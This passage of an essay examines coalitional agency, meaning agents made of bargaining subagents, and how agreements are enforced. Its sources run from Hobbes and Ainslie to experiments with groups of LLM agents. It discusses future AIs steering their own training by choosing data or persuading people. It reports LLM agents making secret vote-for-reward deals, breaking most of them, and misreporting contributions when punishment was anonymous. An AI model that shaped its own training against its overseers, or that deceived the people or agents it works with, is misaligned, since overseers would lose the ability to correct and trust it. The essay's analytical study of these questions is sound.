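A subagent might still accept a loss in the market if a false belief would lead the agent to make a decision the subagent badly wanted. Ngo doesn't resolve this problem, but he sees support for the market in Critch's result that efficient partners bet their influence on their forecasts.

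Actions need a different mechanism because a plan usually works only as a whole. A subagent can profit from predicting one step of a journey, but buying a ticket is useless if another subagent later keeps the agent at home. Ngo therefore proposes auctions for temporary control of the agent. He draws on BRIA, a framework by the AI researcher Abram Demski and others, in which subagents bid for the right to carry out a plan and the winner receives the reward the plan produces.

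Suppose one plan would earn 5 and another would earn 3. If bids cost nothing, the second plan's backer could take control by claiming that the plan would earn 9. If the winner has to pay its bid, that backer would pay 9 for a reward of 3. The payment discourages overstatement but not understatement, since the first plan's backer could win with a bid just above 3. Economists often solve the understatement problem by charging the winner only the second-highest bid.

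Auctions require some way to measure the reward, and subagents with different values will disagree about what counts as success. Markets can't settle this disagreement, because no later observation shows which value was right. Ngo therefore uses voting, specifically the random ballot from Newberry and Ord's moral parliament. The vote produces a set of probabilities, which the agent can use to judge a plan. If 60 percent of the votes favour career and 40 percent favour family, a plan that would probably divide Maria's time between them six to four scores better than one that would divide it nine to one.

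Voting is the weakest of the three mechanisms. As Ngo acknowledges, subagents that can bargain before a random ballot have a reason to make threats, as the parliament's delegates did. The vote that chooses values is therefore not fully incentive-compatible, and the auctions depend on it to define rewards.

Ngo conjectures that ideal bargainers choosing a procedure would often arrive at something like this combination. If so, an observer could again describe the whole agent as having beliefs given by the market prices and goals given by the votes. Ngo has no proof and calls the work vague and tentative.

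### The premises behind the proposal

In the 2024 essay, Ngo asks how an AI's goals might change as it learns. For example, a medieval believer whose highest goal is to keep his soul out of hell might come to think that neither souls nor hell exist. He could then drop the goal or adapt it, perhaps by trying to avoid torture while he is alive. To keep it unchanged, he would have to base his choices on elaborate guesses about a world he no longer believes in. Ngo models such changes as bargains between existing goals and a further goal of making them simpler and more consistent.

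The first assumption is that goals behave like subagents that understand their situation and try to preserve themselves. This is a strong assumption, since researchers disagree about whether even whole AI systems understand their situation. Ngo replies that it is hard to describe human inner conflict without attributing some awareness of this kind to the parts of a person that are in conflict. He finds the assumption plausible for large subagents, such as an entire worldview, and less so for small ones. But a convenient description of human conflict is weak evidence about AI systems, and researchers have not yet observed values bargaining inside a language model.

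The second premise is that bargaining between goals affects how they develop. One objection is that a neural network does not control how training changes it. Ngo answers that future AIs may influence their own training by selecting or creating the data, by choosing what to explore or how to think so as to steer the updates, or by persuading people to change the training. This answer becomes more plausible as AIs do more of the work of building their successors, but it requires an AI that can influence its training in the direction it wants.

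The third premise is that outside incentives don't dominate the agent's behaviour, although they affect the goals' bargaining positions and how easily the goals can make binding agreements. It is unclear what would make these agreements binding. An AI may come to see that an earlier version of itself made a burdensome promise out of ignorance, and the earlier version may have been unable to predict whether its successor would keep it. Ngo suggests that an agent that breaks its past commitments should expect its future self to do the same, so all its versions benefit from a habit of keeping them. This gives the present self a reason to value the habit, but the future self could still abandon it.

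If the premises hold, even a simple early goal can remain influential after more capable ones appear, much as Ngo's childhood goals still affect what he does. The outside world could also change how much influence each subagent has, without direct intervention. For example, a subagent that cares about people might gain influence because it could warn them about the other subagents, even if it never did.

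### Would the members become gears?

After a conference on the foundations of agency, a critic objected to Ngo that if every agent consists of subagents, the division never ends. The critic added that this view seems to exclude obvious agents, such as a simple chess program that searches through moves and scores positions by a fixed formula. Ngo answered that the division stops at subagents with very small tasks. A subagent that picks up a cup works for about a second and hardly needs to plan, so it makes little difference whether we call it a utility maximiser or a habit.

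He also argued that chess is unusual because a program can calculate so far ahead that it can safely ignore rules of thumb. Elsewhere, an agent may need a part that can object to a clever plan without understanding it, because similar plans have failed before. If the agent forced all its parts to use the same concepts, it could lose that warning. This is a good reason to keep several models of the world. The critic replied that an agent can do so without letting them compete. The critic is right on this point, because parts with the same goals can still disagree about whether a plan will work.

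The critic's best example is the Portuguese man o' war, a colony of small organisms. Some form the float, others sting or digest, and none can survive alone. They work together so well that people mistake the colony for a jellyfish. The critic expects the same of any highly optimised coalition: its members would gradually become parts serving a single purpose. Members with distinct goals could also choose a leader at random and let that leader decide everything, which would turn the coalition back into an ordinary utility maximiser.

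Ngo replied that choosing a leader at random would miss large gains. That is true when a good compromise exists, but a coin toss loses nothing in Ngo's earlier example of the ten cakes. Alice and Bob each value every extra cake as much as the last, so an even chance of all ten is worth as much to each of them as a guaranteed five. Ngo conceded that coalitions can collapse into dictatorships, as countries often do, but argued that countries without dictators tend to overtake those that have them. Another reader doubted that this would last once AI can do most human work, since a dictator would then depend less on the population.

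A coalition can also decay without a dictator. The economist Robin Hanson has described how organisations "rot" as their parts become entangled, and Ngo accepts this is a danger when many subagents take part in every decision. Clear boundaries between their responsibilities or an occasional reorganisation might help, although subagents would have reason to distrust a reorganisation imposed from above.

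Another objection is that the members may not need a joint structure. An ordinary agent could decide to listen to others and act as their coalition would want. Ngo thinks that in practice agents form clusters whose members all listen to each other, and that to call something an individual is already to pick out such a cluster. If so, the disagreement is partly about which level of description is most useful. The critic later became less confident in the standard theory of rational belief but remained unconvinced that coalitional agency should replace it.

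### Members as probability distributions

Su Hyeong Lee, Risi Kondor and Ngo give part of the idea a mathematical form in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, released in 2025 and published at a machine learning conference in 2026. They describe an agent by the probability that it will bring about each outcome. An agent that likes cats, for example, has a high probability of stroking one.

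The model has two ways to combine agents A and B. In both, *w* is A's weight, *o* is an outcome, and *P*ₐ(*o*) is the probability that A gives to it. The linear pool takes an average:

*P*(*o*) = *w* × *P*ₐ(*o*) + (1 − *w*) × *P*ᵦ(*o*).

The logarithmic pool multiplies:

*P*(*o*) = *P*ₐ(*o*)^*w* × *P*ᵦ(*o*)^(1 − *w*) / *Z*,

where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The linear pool has the same effect as choosing a member at random and letting it decide. In the logarithmic pool, any member with a positive weight can veto an outcome by giving it a probability of zero.

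To decide whether a member benefits, Lee, Kondor and Ngo take the logarithm of the probability it gives to an outcome as its utility for that outcome. A's gain from joining is then

Σ *P*(*o*) × log *P*ₐ(*o*) − Σ *P*ₐ(*o*) × log *P*ₐ(*o*).

The first sum is A's average utility when the pool determines what happens, and the second is A's average utility when it acts alone. They chose this utility because developers train language models to give high log-probabilities to their training text.

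A construction in the paper's appendix shows how everyone can gain. Suppose Alice and Bob choose where to have lunch. Both usually go to the canteen, but Alice sometimes has sushi and Bob sometimes has curry. The numbers below come from putting 0.1 into the paper's formulas and weighting Alice and Bob equally.

| | Canteen | Sushi | Curry | Gain to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice alone | 89.9% | 10% | 0.1% | |
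| Bob alone | 89.9% | 0.1% | 10% | |
| Linear pool | 89.9% | 5.05% | 5.05% | −0.23 |
| Logarithmic pool | 97.8% | 1.1% | 1.1% | +0.13 |

Alice's utilities are the natural logarithms of her own probabilities, which are about −0.11 for the canteen, −2.30 for sushi and −6.91 for curry. When she decides alone, her average utility is −0.33. The linear pool lowers it to −0.56 because she has curry about one day in twenty. The logarithmic pool raises it to −0.20 because she goes to the canteen more often and has hardly any curry, which she almost vetoes. Bob's results are the same with sushi and curry exchanged.

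Lee, Kondor and Ngo prove that no linear pool can help some members without hurting others. This is because a linear pool is less predictable than its members are on average, unless they are all alike, and the paper's measure of gain penalises unpredictability. A random ballot among the subagents is a linear pool, so by this measure it cannot benefit them all unless they bargain first, as the delegates in Newberry and Ord's parliament do.

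They also prove that two members cannot both gain from a logarithmic pool if only two outcomes are possible. Suppose Alice chooses the canteen 60 percent of the time, Bob chooses it 90 percent of the time, and the only alternative is sushi. With equal weights, the pooled probability of the canteen is 78.6 percent. Alice gains 0.08 because the canteen is her more likely choice and pooling raises its probability. Bob loses 0.25 because it is his more likely choice too, and pooling lowers its probability. If they had different favourites, pooling would make each person's favourite less likely than that person had it, and both would lose.

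With three or more outcomes, there are groups of any size in which everyone gains, but not every group can do this. If each member is almost certain of a different outcome, someone loses whatever the weights are. Members that differ very slightly from the pool generally can't all gain either. A member can also gain while one of its parts loses. If smaller subagents together reproduce a member's behaviour, replacing the member with them leaves the pool unchanged, but one of them may still lose. Similarly, a country can benefit from joining a union while one of its regions suffers.

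### Does the gain measure an interest?

In the lunch example, Alice gains by the formula's measure even though she has sushi about a ninth as often as before. If she had it one day in ten because she enjoys variety, the pool has taken away something she wanted. The formula still counts this as a gain because it assumes that she likes her most frequent choice best and that having it every day would be ideal for her.

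A proof in the paper makes the same point more generally. Unless a member finds all outcomes equally likely, it gains from joining a more extreme copy of itself, one that chooses likely outcomes more often and unlikely ones less often. The only change is that the member becomes more predictable, since it has learned nothing and obtained nothing from anyone else.

The gain also depends on the fallback point, which assumes that Alice, when alone, chooses at random in proportion to her probabilities. Her supposed utilities would be highest if she always went to the canteen, which would give her −0.11, compared with −0.20 from the pool. If her fallback were the best she could do alone, as it usually is in bargaining theory, she would lose by joining. So would any other member, since a pool can never give a member more than always getting their favourite.

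This also limits what the impossibility result for two outcomes means. When Alice goes to the canteen 60 percent of the time and Bob goes 90 percent of the time, both would gain by the paper's own measure if they always went, but the pool cannot reach that agreement. If Bob falsely claimed to go 99 percent of the time, the pool would go 92.4 percent of the time, and both would gain compared with acting alone, Alice by 0.13 and Bob by 0.05. A logarithmic pool is therefore not incentive-compatible, and the model does not cover the strategic behaviour that coalitional agency is supposed to manage.

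Training rewards a language model for predicting existing text, not for always writing the text it finds most likely, so the argument from training does not show that the model's probabilities represent what it wants. The measure is useful for comparing a group's behaviour with a member's typical behaviour, but the theorems show little about whether a coalition serves its members' interests unless their probabilities represent what they want.

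### Suppressing an unwanted persona

Lee, Kondor and Ngo also apply the model to the Waluigi effect, a reported problem in which users may find it easier to make a language model act in the opposite way after developers train it to be helpful. The effect is named after the spiteful counterpart of the video-game character Luigi. In the paper, Luigi is a helpful persona, Waluigi is a persona that tends to favour the outputs Luigi disfavours, and the language model's behaviour is a logarithmic pool of all its personas.

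If developers increase Luigi's weight but keep the model's overall behaviour almost unchanged, for example to preserve its other abilities, other personas must offset most of his extra influence. Suppose his weight rises by 0.1 and his profile has a strength of 1, so he pushes the behaviour by 0.1. If the developers allow a total change of only 0.04, other personas must cancel at least 0.06. A Waluigi that pushes half as strongly in the opposite direction would need at least 0.12 more weight to do this alone.

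This does not prove that strengthening Luigi always strengthens Waluigi, because the developers could instead offset the change by taking weight from another helpful persona. For a model with a single Waluigi, the paper gives a simple lower bound on Waluigi's growth, assuming that no other persona loses weight. But the weights must sum to one, so under that assumption Waluigi must shrink when Luigi gains weight. The bound can require Waluigi to grow only if the extra weight comes from personas that neither favour nor oppose Luigi. Even then, the paper assumes that the model's overall behaviour stays nearly the same, so harmful outputs need not become more common.

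A second theorem compares two ways to reduce harmful outputs when developers can change the model's behaviour only slightly. They can reinforce Luigi, or first bring out Waluigi and then suppress it. The second method can reduce harmful outputs more if Waluigi makes possible a change to the model that the existing personas did not, and if that change affects those outputs.

For example, suppose a model gives harmful answers 10 percent of the time. The largest possible reduction is roughly the permitted change times a number that measures how well the available adjustments target those answers. If the permitted change is 0.1 and the number is 0.12, the rate can fall by about 1.2 percentage points. If Waluigi adds an independent adjustment with a value of 0.16, the combined number is √(0.12² + 0.16²) = 0.2, and the rate can fall by about 2 points.

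The theorem holds because an additional useful adjustment improves the best available result. Its limit on how much the model may change does not count the first step, in which developers make the model more hostile. Ordinary training also adjusts the whole network and may be able to make the same change without bringing out Waluigi. Lee, Kondor and Ngo describe their analysis as a theoretical baseline and do not claim that its personas match identifiable parts of any real model. Developers would need experimental evidence that the method works before deliberately training a model to misbehave.

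## What makes an agreement hold: authority, retaliation and self-binding

The members of a coalition keep their own goals, so any of them may later gain by breaking the rules. Some rules give no one a reason to break them. Once Alice has cut the cake, for example, Bob can only hurt himself by taking the piece he likes less. But on the Syr Darya, the downstream states receive their water months before their fuel is due, so they need a reason to deliver the fuel afterwards. A higher authority could punish them if they don't, Kyrgyzstan could retaliate the next year, or they could bind themselves in advance.

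### Hobbes's argument for a sovereign

Only a common power will do, according to Hobbes in *Leviathan* (1651, modernised edition 2007). He reached this conclusion in steps:

1. People want to live in safety, but they also love liberty and power over others, and their passions lead them to favour themselves and take revenge.
2. Promises alone do not restrain these passions. People keep them only when it is safe to do so, and it is safe only if some power frightens everyone else into keeping theirs.
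3. Without such a power, each person may justly rely on his own strength. States in this position try to weaken their neighbours for the sake of their own security.
4. A small alliance gives little protection, because a few extra fighters on the other side can decide a battle and so encourage an attack.
5. A large alliance fails as well if its members follow their own judgement. They hinder each other in war, and when the common enemy has gone they fight among themselves.
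6. They must therefore give all their strength, permanently, to one man or one assembly whose decisions count as everyone's own.

The founders create this sovereign when each promises every other, "I will give up my right to govern myself if you give up yours."

In the river game, Kyrgyzstan always did better by 1 point if it stored its water. If a sovereign takes 2 points from anyone who breaks the barter, releasing the water becomes better by 1 point, whatever the other side does. Any fine above 1 point makes releasing the water the better choice, and if both sides expect the fine to be enforced, neither breaks the barter and so nobody is fined.

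Hobbes considered the objection that bees and ants live together peacefully without a sovereign. He replied that their common good is the same as each one's private good, whereas people compare themselves with others, think they could govern better than their rulers, and use words to make good things look bad. His argument for a sovereign concerns parties whose goals differ. So by his reasoning, the organisms in a Portuguese man o' war need no sovereign, and neither would subagents that had come to share a single purpose.

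The last step is the least convincing, because the river states need only a power that can enforce one exchange, not one that controls everything they do. Hobbes thought a limited power would not survive, and he based this on his account of what the sovereign owes its subjects.

### Who binds the sovereign?

Hobbes argued that the sovereign makes no contract with its subjects. It cannot make one with the whole people, because they are not a single party until they have a sovereign. A separate contract with each subject would become void once the sovereign held power, because every subject has authorised whatever it does. So a sovereign can act wickedly, but in Hobbes's sense it cannot treat a subject unjustly, and its subjects may not punish or replace it. It also decides which doctrines threaten the peace, who may speak to crowds and which books may be published. Those who voted against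 it owe it the same obedience as everyone else.

This seems to recreate the problem at a higher level. If people love power and keep their promises only out of fear, a sovereign that fears nobody has no reliable reason to protect anyone. John Locke later compared people who submit to such a sovereign to people who guard against polecats and foxes but think it safe to let lions devour them. Moscow had this kind of power over the Syr Darya, and no one could make it take the Aral Sea into account.

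Hobbes answered that conditions on the sovereign would be useless. If some subjects accuse the sovereign of breaking a condition and it denies the charge, the two sides can settle the matter only by fighting, unless a judge stands above them both. That judge would then be the real sovereign, and someone could still ask who will bind the judge.

This answer proves that enforcement from above has to stop somewhere, but not that it must stop at a single ruler. A parliament, a court and an army can each depend on the others' cooperation, so that whichever breaks the rules loses help it needs. With no higher power to enforce the rules, they restrain each other by threatening to stop cooperating, so even a state with a strong central authority may depend on retaliation.

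### Retaliation when dealings repeat

In the 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs to play the prisoner's dilemma against each other repeatedly. *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) notes that a program called Tit for Tat was effective in two of these tournaments. It cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

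Suppose both sides on the river follow this rule, and Kyrgyzstan considers storing its water for one summer. It would get 3 that year instead of 2, but the downstream side would keep its fuel the next year. If Kyrgyzstan then returned to the deal, it would get 0 that year, for a total of 3 over the two years instead of 4, and both sides would cooperate again afterwards. If it kept storing its water, it would get 1 instead of 2 in every later year.

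Whether cheating pays depends on the probability *p* that the two sides will deal with each other again the following year. A single lapse gains 1 now and costs 2 next year, so its expected cost is 2*p*. Permanent cheating also gains 1 now, and its expected cost is

*p* + *p*² + *p*³ + … = *p* / (1 − *p*).

Both losses exceed the gain once *p* is above one half. With an 80 percent chance of another year, for example, the average loss is 1.6 from a single lapse and 4 from permanent cheating.

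This gives a deal some force without a sovereign, contrary to the second step of Hobbes's argument. But it fails if both sides know which year will be the last. Nobody can punish cheating in that year, so both will cheat. Nothing they do in the year before can change that, so they will cheat then too, and so on back to the first year. Each side must also be able to see what the other has done. If the downstream side mistakes a drought for a breach and keeps its fuel, Kyrgyzstan retaliates the next year, the downstream side retaliates for that, and the two take turns getting 3 and 0, so each averages 1.5 a year instead of 2.

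The victim must also remain strong enough to retaliate, and it may not if power is shifting, as in Fearon's commitment problem. In a larger group, retaliation can also hit the wrong party. If Kazakhstan delivers its coal but Uzbekistan withholds its gas, Kyrgyzstan can hardly withhold water from Uzbekistan while sending it to Kazakhstan.

Dai and colleagues also mention Eckhart Arnold's argument that variants of Axelrod's model overturn Axelrod's conclusion. The calculation for the river does not depend on those tournaments, but it shows only that cooperation can last. Mutual cheating can last too, since neither side gains by being the first to stop. The river states dealt with each other every year throughout the 1990s and still broke their agreements.

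### Willpower as a bargain with later selves

Retaliation is harder to imagine within one person. If Maria breaks her resolution tonight, the Maria of next week bears the consequences but cannot punish the earlier self who enjoyed the lapse. The psychiatrist George Ainslie nevertheless explains willpower as a bargain among a person's successive selves.

His account begins with the way people value delayed rewards. Foxall (2016), in *Metacognitive Control of Categorial Neurobehavioral Decision Systems*, gives the formula:

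value = amount / (1 + *k* × delay),

where *k* measures impatience. If *k* is 1 and the delay is in days, then 50 after one day is worth 50/2 = 25, while 100 after four days is worth 100/5 = 20. The person takes the smaller reward. But she would have chosen differently in advance.

| When she considers the choice | Value of 50 | Value of 100, three days later |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven days before the smaller reward | 4.2 | 6.7 |
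| Two days before | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| One day before | 25 | 20 |

This pattern explains how someone can sincerely make a resolution and then break it without learning anything new. It does not arise if she discounts every day of delay by the same percentage, as a bank does. The extra three days then always reduce the value of the larger reward by the same proportion, so she does not change her preference as the rewards get closer.

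Now suppose she will face the same choice four times, ten days apart, and she decides about all four at once.

| Choice | Value of taking 50 | Value of waiting for 100 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 25.00 | 20.00 |
| Second | 4.17 | 6.67 |
| Third | 2.27 | 4.00 |
| Fourth | 1.56 | 2.86 |
| All four | 33.0 | 33.5 |

The first choice still favours the smaller reward, but the other three favour the larger one by slightly more in total. Ainslie calls this bundling. (Three choices would not be enough in this example, because the totals would be 31.4 and 30.7.)

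Nobody can commit to all four choices today. Today's self does best by taking the 50 now while the later selves wait, a result it values at 38.5. It values the result at 33.5 if every self waits, 33.0 if every self gives in, and 28.0 if only today's self waits. The four results have the same order as the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, so today's self has a reason to cheat.

On Ainslie's account, the selves cooperate because each treats its own choice as a precedent. If Maria answers a message at dinner tonight, she has reason to expect to do so at later dinners, and she loses hope that a rule against it will work. That expectation takes the place of retaliation. Ngo's suggestion that an agent should keep its past promises so that it can trust its future self relies on the same link between present and future choices.

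The link between today's choice and the later ones has to be strong. In the example, today's self loses 5 points by waiting and would gain 5.5 if the three later selves waited too. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the chance that they will wait by about 91 percentage points. If Maria faced ten such choices instead of four, an increase of about 51 points would be enough. By this reckoning, a rule that covers every dinner is easier to keep than a rule for the rest of the month. Excuses are dangerous because they weaken the link. If Maria can tell herself that tonight's client is a special case, tonight's lapse sets no precedent, and she can still expect to follow the rule later.

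### The evidence for Ainslie's account

Preferences commonly reverse as a reward gets closer, and Foxall links steep discounting to addiction. Experiments also support bundling. Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello found that students chose larger, later rewards more often when one decision settled a whole series, and Ainslie and John Monterosso found a similar effect in rats. These results support the claim that adding up a series of rewards favors the larger, later ones more strongly than they support the claim that people bargain with their later selves. The experimenters tied the choices together, so the subjects did not have to rely on their later selves, and rats probably do not treat their choices as precedents.

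A rival explanation of the reversals is that two systems in the brain compete. Foxall describes an impulsive system and an executive system that plans ahead, and reports a brain-imaging study in which immediate rewards activated regions involved in emotion, while delayed ones activated regions involved in reasoning. Such competition can reverse a person's preferences even if neither system's preferences change. Suppose the impulsive system values only rewards available today, the executive system does not discount at all, and the person acts on the average of the two values. A reward of 60 today is worth 60 to both systems. A reward of 100 in three days is worth 0 to the impulsive system and 100 to the executive one, which averages 50, so she takes the 60. Ten days earlier, the smaller reward would have averaged 30 and the larger one 50, so she would have planned to wait.

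If this explanation is right, the two systems in conflict exist at the same time, and self-control may depend on how strong the executive system is. Foxall adds a higher level of reflective thought, where the person considers the demands of both systems and settles the conflict. This is closer to rule by an internal authority than to a truce between successive selves. The two explanations are compatible, since a reflective person could use bundling to strengthen her long-term interests. But the discount curve alone cannot show that a bargain is taking place.

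Maria can also leave as little as possible to trust. If she gives her phone to her children before dinner, her later self will have to ask them for it back. This kind of self-binding makes the children an outside authority for one evening, and it has the usual drawback that they may refuse when a call really is urgent.

### From robbery to obedience

Researchers have started to test ideas about authority and punishment on groups of language-model agents, which are programs whose actions a language model chooses. *Artificial Leviathan*, by Dai and colleagues, is an early attempt to reproduce Hobbes's story. It used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which later models have long surpassed, to run nine agents. Each began with ten units of land and two of food, and ate one unit of food a day. Agents could farm, trade, give things away or rob each other.

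The victim of a robbery could fight or concede. An agent that conceded became the robber's permanent subordinate. The robber could take whatever it liked from the subordinate, but was supposed to protect it from everyone else. If the robber later conceded to a third agent, all its subordinates became that agent's subordinates too.

All four runs with the standard settings ended with a single agent ruling the rest, in one case on day 21. The table gives average shares of all actions across 85 runs with various settings.

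| Action | Before there was one ruler | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted robbery | 39.1% | 3.7% |
| Robbery that the victim resisted | 31.2% | 1.0% |
| Farming | 47.7% | 73.7% |
| Offer of trade | 13.2% | 22.8% |

Memory helped the agents unite under one ruler. When they could remember only one day, this took them over 90 days on average, perhaps because they kept forgetting who usually won.

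The instructions account for much of the result. Dai and colleagues told the agents that fighting back stopped being worthwhile only after many defeats by the same robber. They then told each subordinate that it must always accept its superior's actions and could not act against that superior. Subordinates therefore could not add to the count of resisted robberies by resisting their ruler, who was guaranteed obedience without having to earn it. The simulation illustrates what Hobbes described, but it does not test his claim that subjects would find the arrangement worth keeping. The reported measures count robberies and trades, and do not show whether subordinates ended up with more food than they would have had alone.

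### Elected leaders

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) studied leaders who had no power to punish. Eight agents fished from a shared lake for up to six cycles. In each cycle, four candidates proposed policies and the other agents elected one. Everyone then decided privately how much to catch. The remaining fish multiplied by a random factor between 1 and 3, up to the lake's fixed limit. With a full lake and an average factor of 2, each agent could take 6.25 units and leave enough for the stock to recover.

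The researchers gave the candidates different characters. An altruistic candidate put the group's catch above its own, a prosocial one valued both, an individualistic one cared about its own, and a competitive one wanted to do better than the rest. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and some runs with GPT-4.1 used twenty agents. Across all 640 simulations, groups with elected leaders caught 55.4 percent more fish than groups without leaders and survived more than twice as long. They also did better on average than groups with one fixed leader.

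| Leadership | Average cycles survived | Runs that lasted to the end | Total catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 0% | 118 |
| Elected | 4.5 | 63% | 179 |
| Fixed, prosocial | 5.8 | 90% | 221 |
| Fixed, competitive | 1.1 | 0% | 101 |

Groups did better under a permanent prosocial leader than under elections, but very badly under a permanent competitive leader. Elections produced better results than the average fixed leader, mainly because they let groups avoid the bad ones, and competitive candidates often received no votes. This partly answers the objection about unbound sovereigns, because a group that doesn't know in advance who will rule well may accept somewhat worse results in return for the chance to choose again.

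The comparison with leaderless groups is not quite a fair test of Hobbes's view that a leader who cannot punish anyone makes no difference. The groups with elections contained four agents that were not neutral, some of which were instructed to care about others, while the leaderless groups contained only neutral agents. Altruistic candidates in these runs took about 3 to 5 units each, less than the sustainable 6.25, so part of the benefit may have come from their restraint. The winner's policy also appeared in every agent's instructions, and developers train language models to follow instructions. Faulkner and colleagues leave the enforcement of group rules to later work.

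### Managers who can punish

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, August 2026) gave the leader power to enforce cooperation. The study used a public goods game, a prisoner's dilemma for a group. In each of 20 rounds, five agents received 20 tokens each and decided how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally. Each agent ends the round with 32 tokens if all five contribute everything, but an agent that keeps its tokens while the others contribute everything ends with 45.6.

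A manager saw what each agent had contributed and could spend its own tokens on rewards and punishments. Every token spent on punishment took three from the target. The free-rider in the example gains 13.6 tokens, so the manager could wipe out the gain by spending 5. If the punishment led the free-rider to contribute 20 tokens in the next round, the manager's share of the extra money would be 6.4 tokens, which is more than the punishment cost.

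Seyedin and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus, instructing the agents to maximise their own earnings. They counted an agent as cooperating in any round where it contributed something. Without messages or a manager, cooperation ranged from 100 percent for groups of Claude agents to zero for Qwen, with Grok at 16 percent. With a manager, cooperation rose to 100 percent for Grok and to between 56 and 76 percent for Qwen. The researchers conclude that enforcement gets agents to cooperate when they would otherwise defect.

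Their own figures suggest that communication may account for most of the manager's apparent effect. The groups with managers could exchange messages, whereas those in the first comparison could not. In a separate experiment without a manager, open communication alone raised Grok from 4.5 to 95 percent and Qwen to 62 percent.

Mixed groups give a cleaner test of authority, because they could exchange messages with or without a manager. With an elected manager, all six combinations of models cooperated 99 to 100 percent of the time. Without one, cooperation fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in every combination that included Qwen, and hardly changed in the one that did not. But a group of four Claude agents and one Qwen agent still cooperated 99.5 percent of the time without a manager. Authority seems to have mattered most when a group contained more than one agent inclined to cheat.

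The experiments also show that agents can compete for the office itself. When Seyedin and colleagues paid the manager 5 tokens a round, more agents offered each other private deals, such as votes in return for rewards.

| Model | Deals offered per 100 turns, no salary | With a salary |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Claude | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Gemini | 0 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 4.2 |
| Grok | 0 | 1.4 |
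| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

The agents kept only 18 percent of the deals the researchers could trace from start to finish. Nobody enforced these promises, and secrecy kept the rest of the group from punishing those who broke them. Secrecy also seemed to make the agents less honest about their contributions. When everyone could see whom the manager punished and why, Claude, GPT-4o and Grok never broke their promises about what they would contribute. When punishment was anonymous, they broke 2.0, 2.4 and 4.3 percent of them, respectively.

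Elections did little to discipline managers. Groups of identical models never replaced their manager in 27 elections, and mixed groups replaced theirs in 4 out of 48. Seyedin and colleagues compare this with human leaders who stay too long. The comparison may be too harsh, because a group in which everyone already contributes has little reason to change its manager.

Small differences in this study deserve little weight. Each condition had only five trials, with no reported measure of how much they varied. Gemini cooperated 96 percent of the time in one experiment without messages or a manager, but 55.5 percent in another that seems to have had the same conditions.

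### Sanctions and norms among equals

Groups can also punish without a leader. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) simulated simple agents that followed fixed rules and could punish anyone who overfished, at some loss to themselves. When the researchers switched punishment off after 15 rounds, cooperation declined and the fish stock ran down faster.

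They then replaced the simple agents with seven language models. The agents did not know the formula that linked their fishing to their income, and had to learn it from results and from each other. They could punish individuals, and in each round they proposed and voted on a norm for the whole group. Altruistic agents started with a belief such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", and selfish agents started with an instruction to catch as much as possible. A run ended when the fish were nearly gone, when the first agent starved, or after 50 rounds.

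Altruistic groups of the larger models survived longer than selfish ones when fish bred slowly, while groups of the smaller models soon collapsed whatever their starting beliefs. Selfish groups of the smaller models often did better when fish bred quickly, because altruists sometimes caught too little to live on. Among the simple agents, groups that were half altruistic and half selfish did best when fish were plentiful, but the language models did not consistently show this pattern. In the plentiful lake, the choice of model explained about 28 percent of the variation in survival, compared with about 2 percent for the mixture of altruists and selfish agents.

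Voting on a norm helped groups survive longer than copying successful neighbours did. In a further test with three of the models, groups that could do neither survived for 16.2 rounds on average, compared with 17.6 for those that could only copy and 27.1 for those that could only vote. Selfish groups that could only vote survived for 38.2 rounds. Copying can spread the habits of whoever has just overfished successfully, while a vote gives everyone a common standard.

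Punishment, however, does not always affect language models as it affects people. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, repeated a well-known public goods experiment with models from the Qwen 2.5 family. Four players each receive 20 tokens in each of ten rounds, and every token put in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each player. People usually contribute about half at first and gradually less after that, but they contribute more when they can fine each other. Teo found no such gain among the models. Their contributions stayed level or rose even without fines, so there was no decline for punishment to prevent. The models also seemed to choose a strategy at the start and not revise it in response to earlier rounds. If so, fines would not change how they played.

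Teo also found that the models cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, as the theory predicts. But when the instructions announced the last round, the models did not start to cheat in it. They seem to have responded to the type of game without working out whether the other players could still retaliate. The study is a working draft and covers one family of models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. Teo cites a benchmark by Affonso, with 25 models, in which cooperation did collapse in the last round.

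### What a role in a prompt can show

Most of these experiments represent a value system with a few sentences of instructions. This is enough to show how a particular model behaves under particular rules, which is useful to anyone planning to deploy such agents in groups. The experiments can also expose a flaw in a mechanism. If agents trade votes for rewards as soon as the manager has a salary, a designer should expect more capable agents to do the same.

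This evidence cannot show that the agents have reached a compromise between values they would otherwise defend. An agent told to be selfish may drop the role after a few rounds, as the small effect of starting beliefs in Gupta and colleagues' study suggests. It may also keep the role because it is following instructions, in which case its selfishness and its obedience to a leader both come from following instructions. Small or old models also cannot reveal how strong agents would behave, since an agent that does not think about the last round cannot plan to betray its partners in it.

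Many of the groups also consist of copies of one model, so they test coordination more than compromise. Even agents with the same objective can fail to coordinate. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), four agents share a renewable reserve of electricity, and each aims to keep its own supply running. The paper attributes their self-defeating over-use of the reserve to a failure of coordination.

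### Groups that write their own laws

A better test would put agents in a situation where their interests conflict, whatever character their instructions describe. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) does this with a simulated fishery. Each of five agents needs seven fish a round for twelve rounds and starves if its savings run out. The agents can propose laws, written as short computer programs, and pass them by majority vote. The simulation then applies each law automatically, so no agent can break it. Laws can limit catches, move savings between agents or expel a member.

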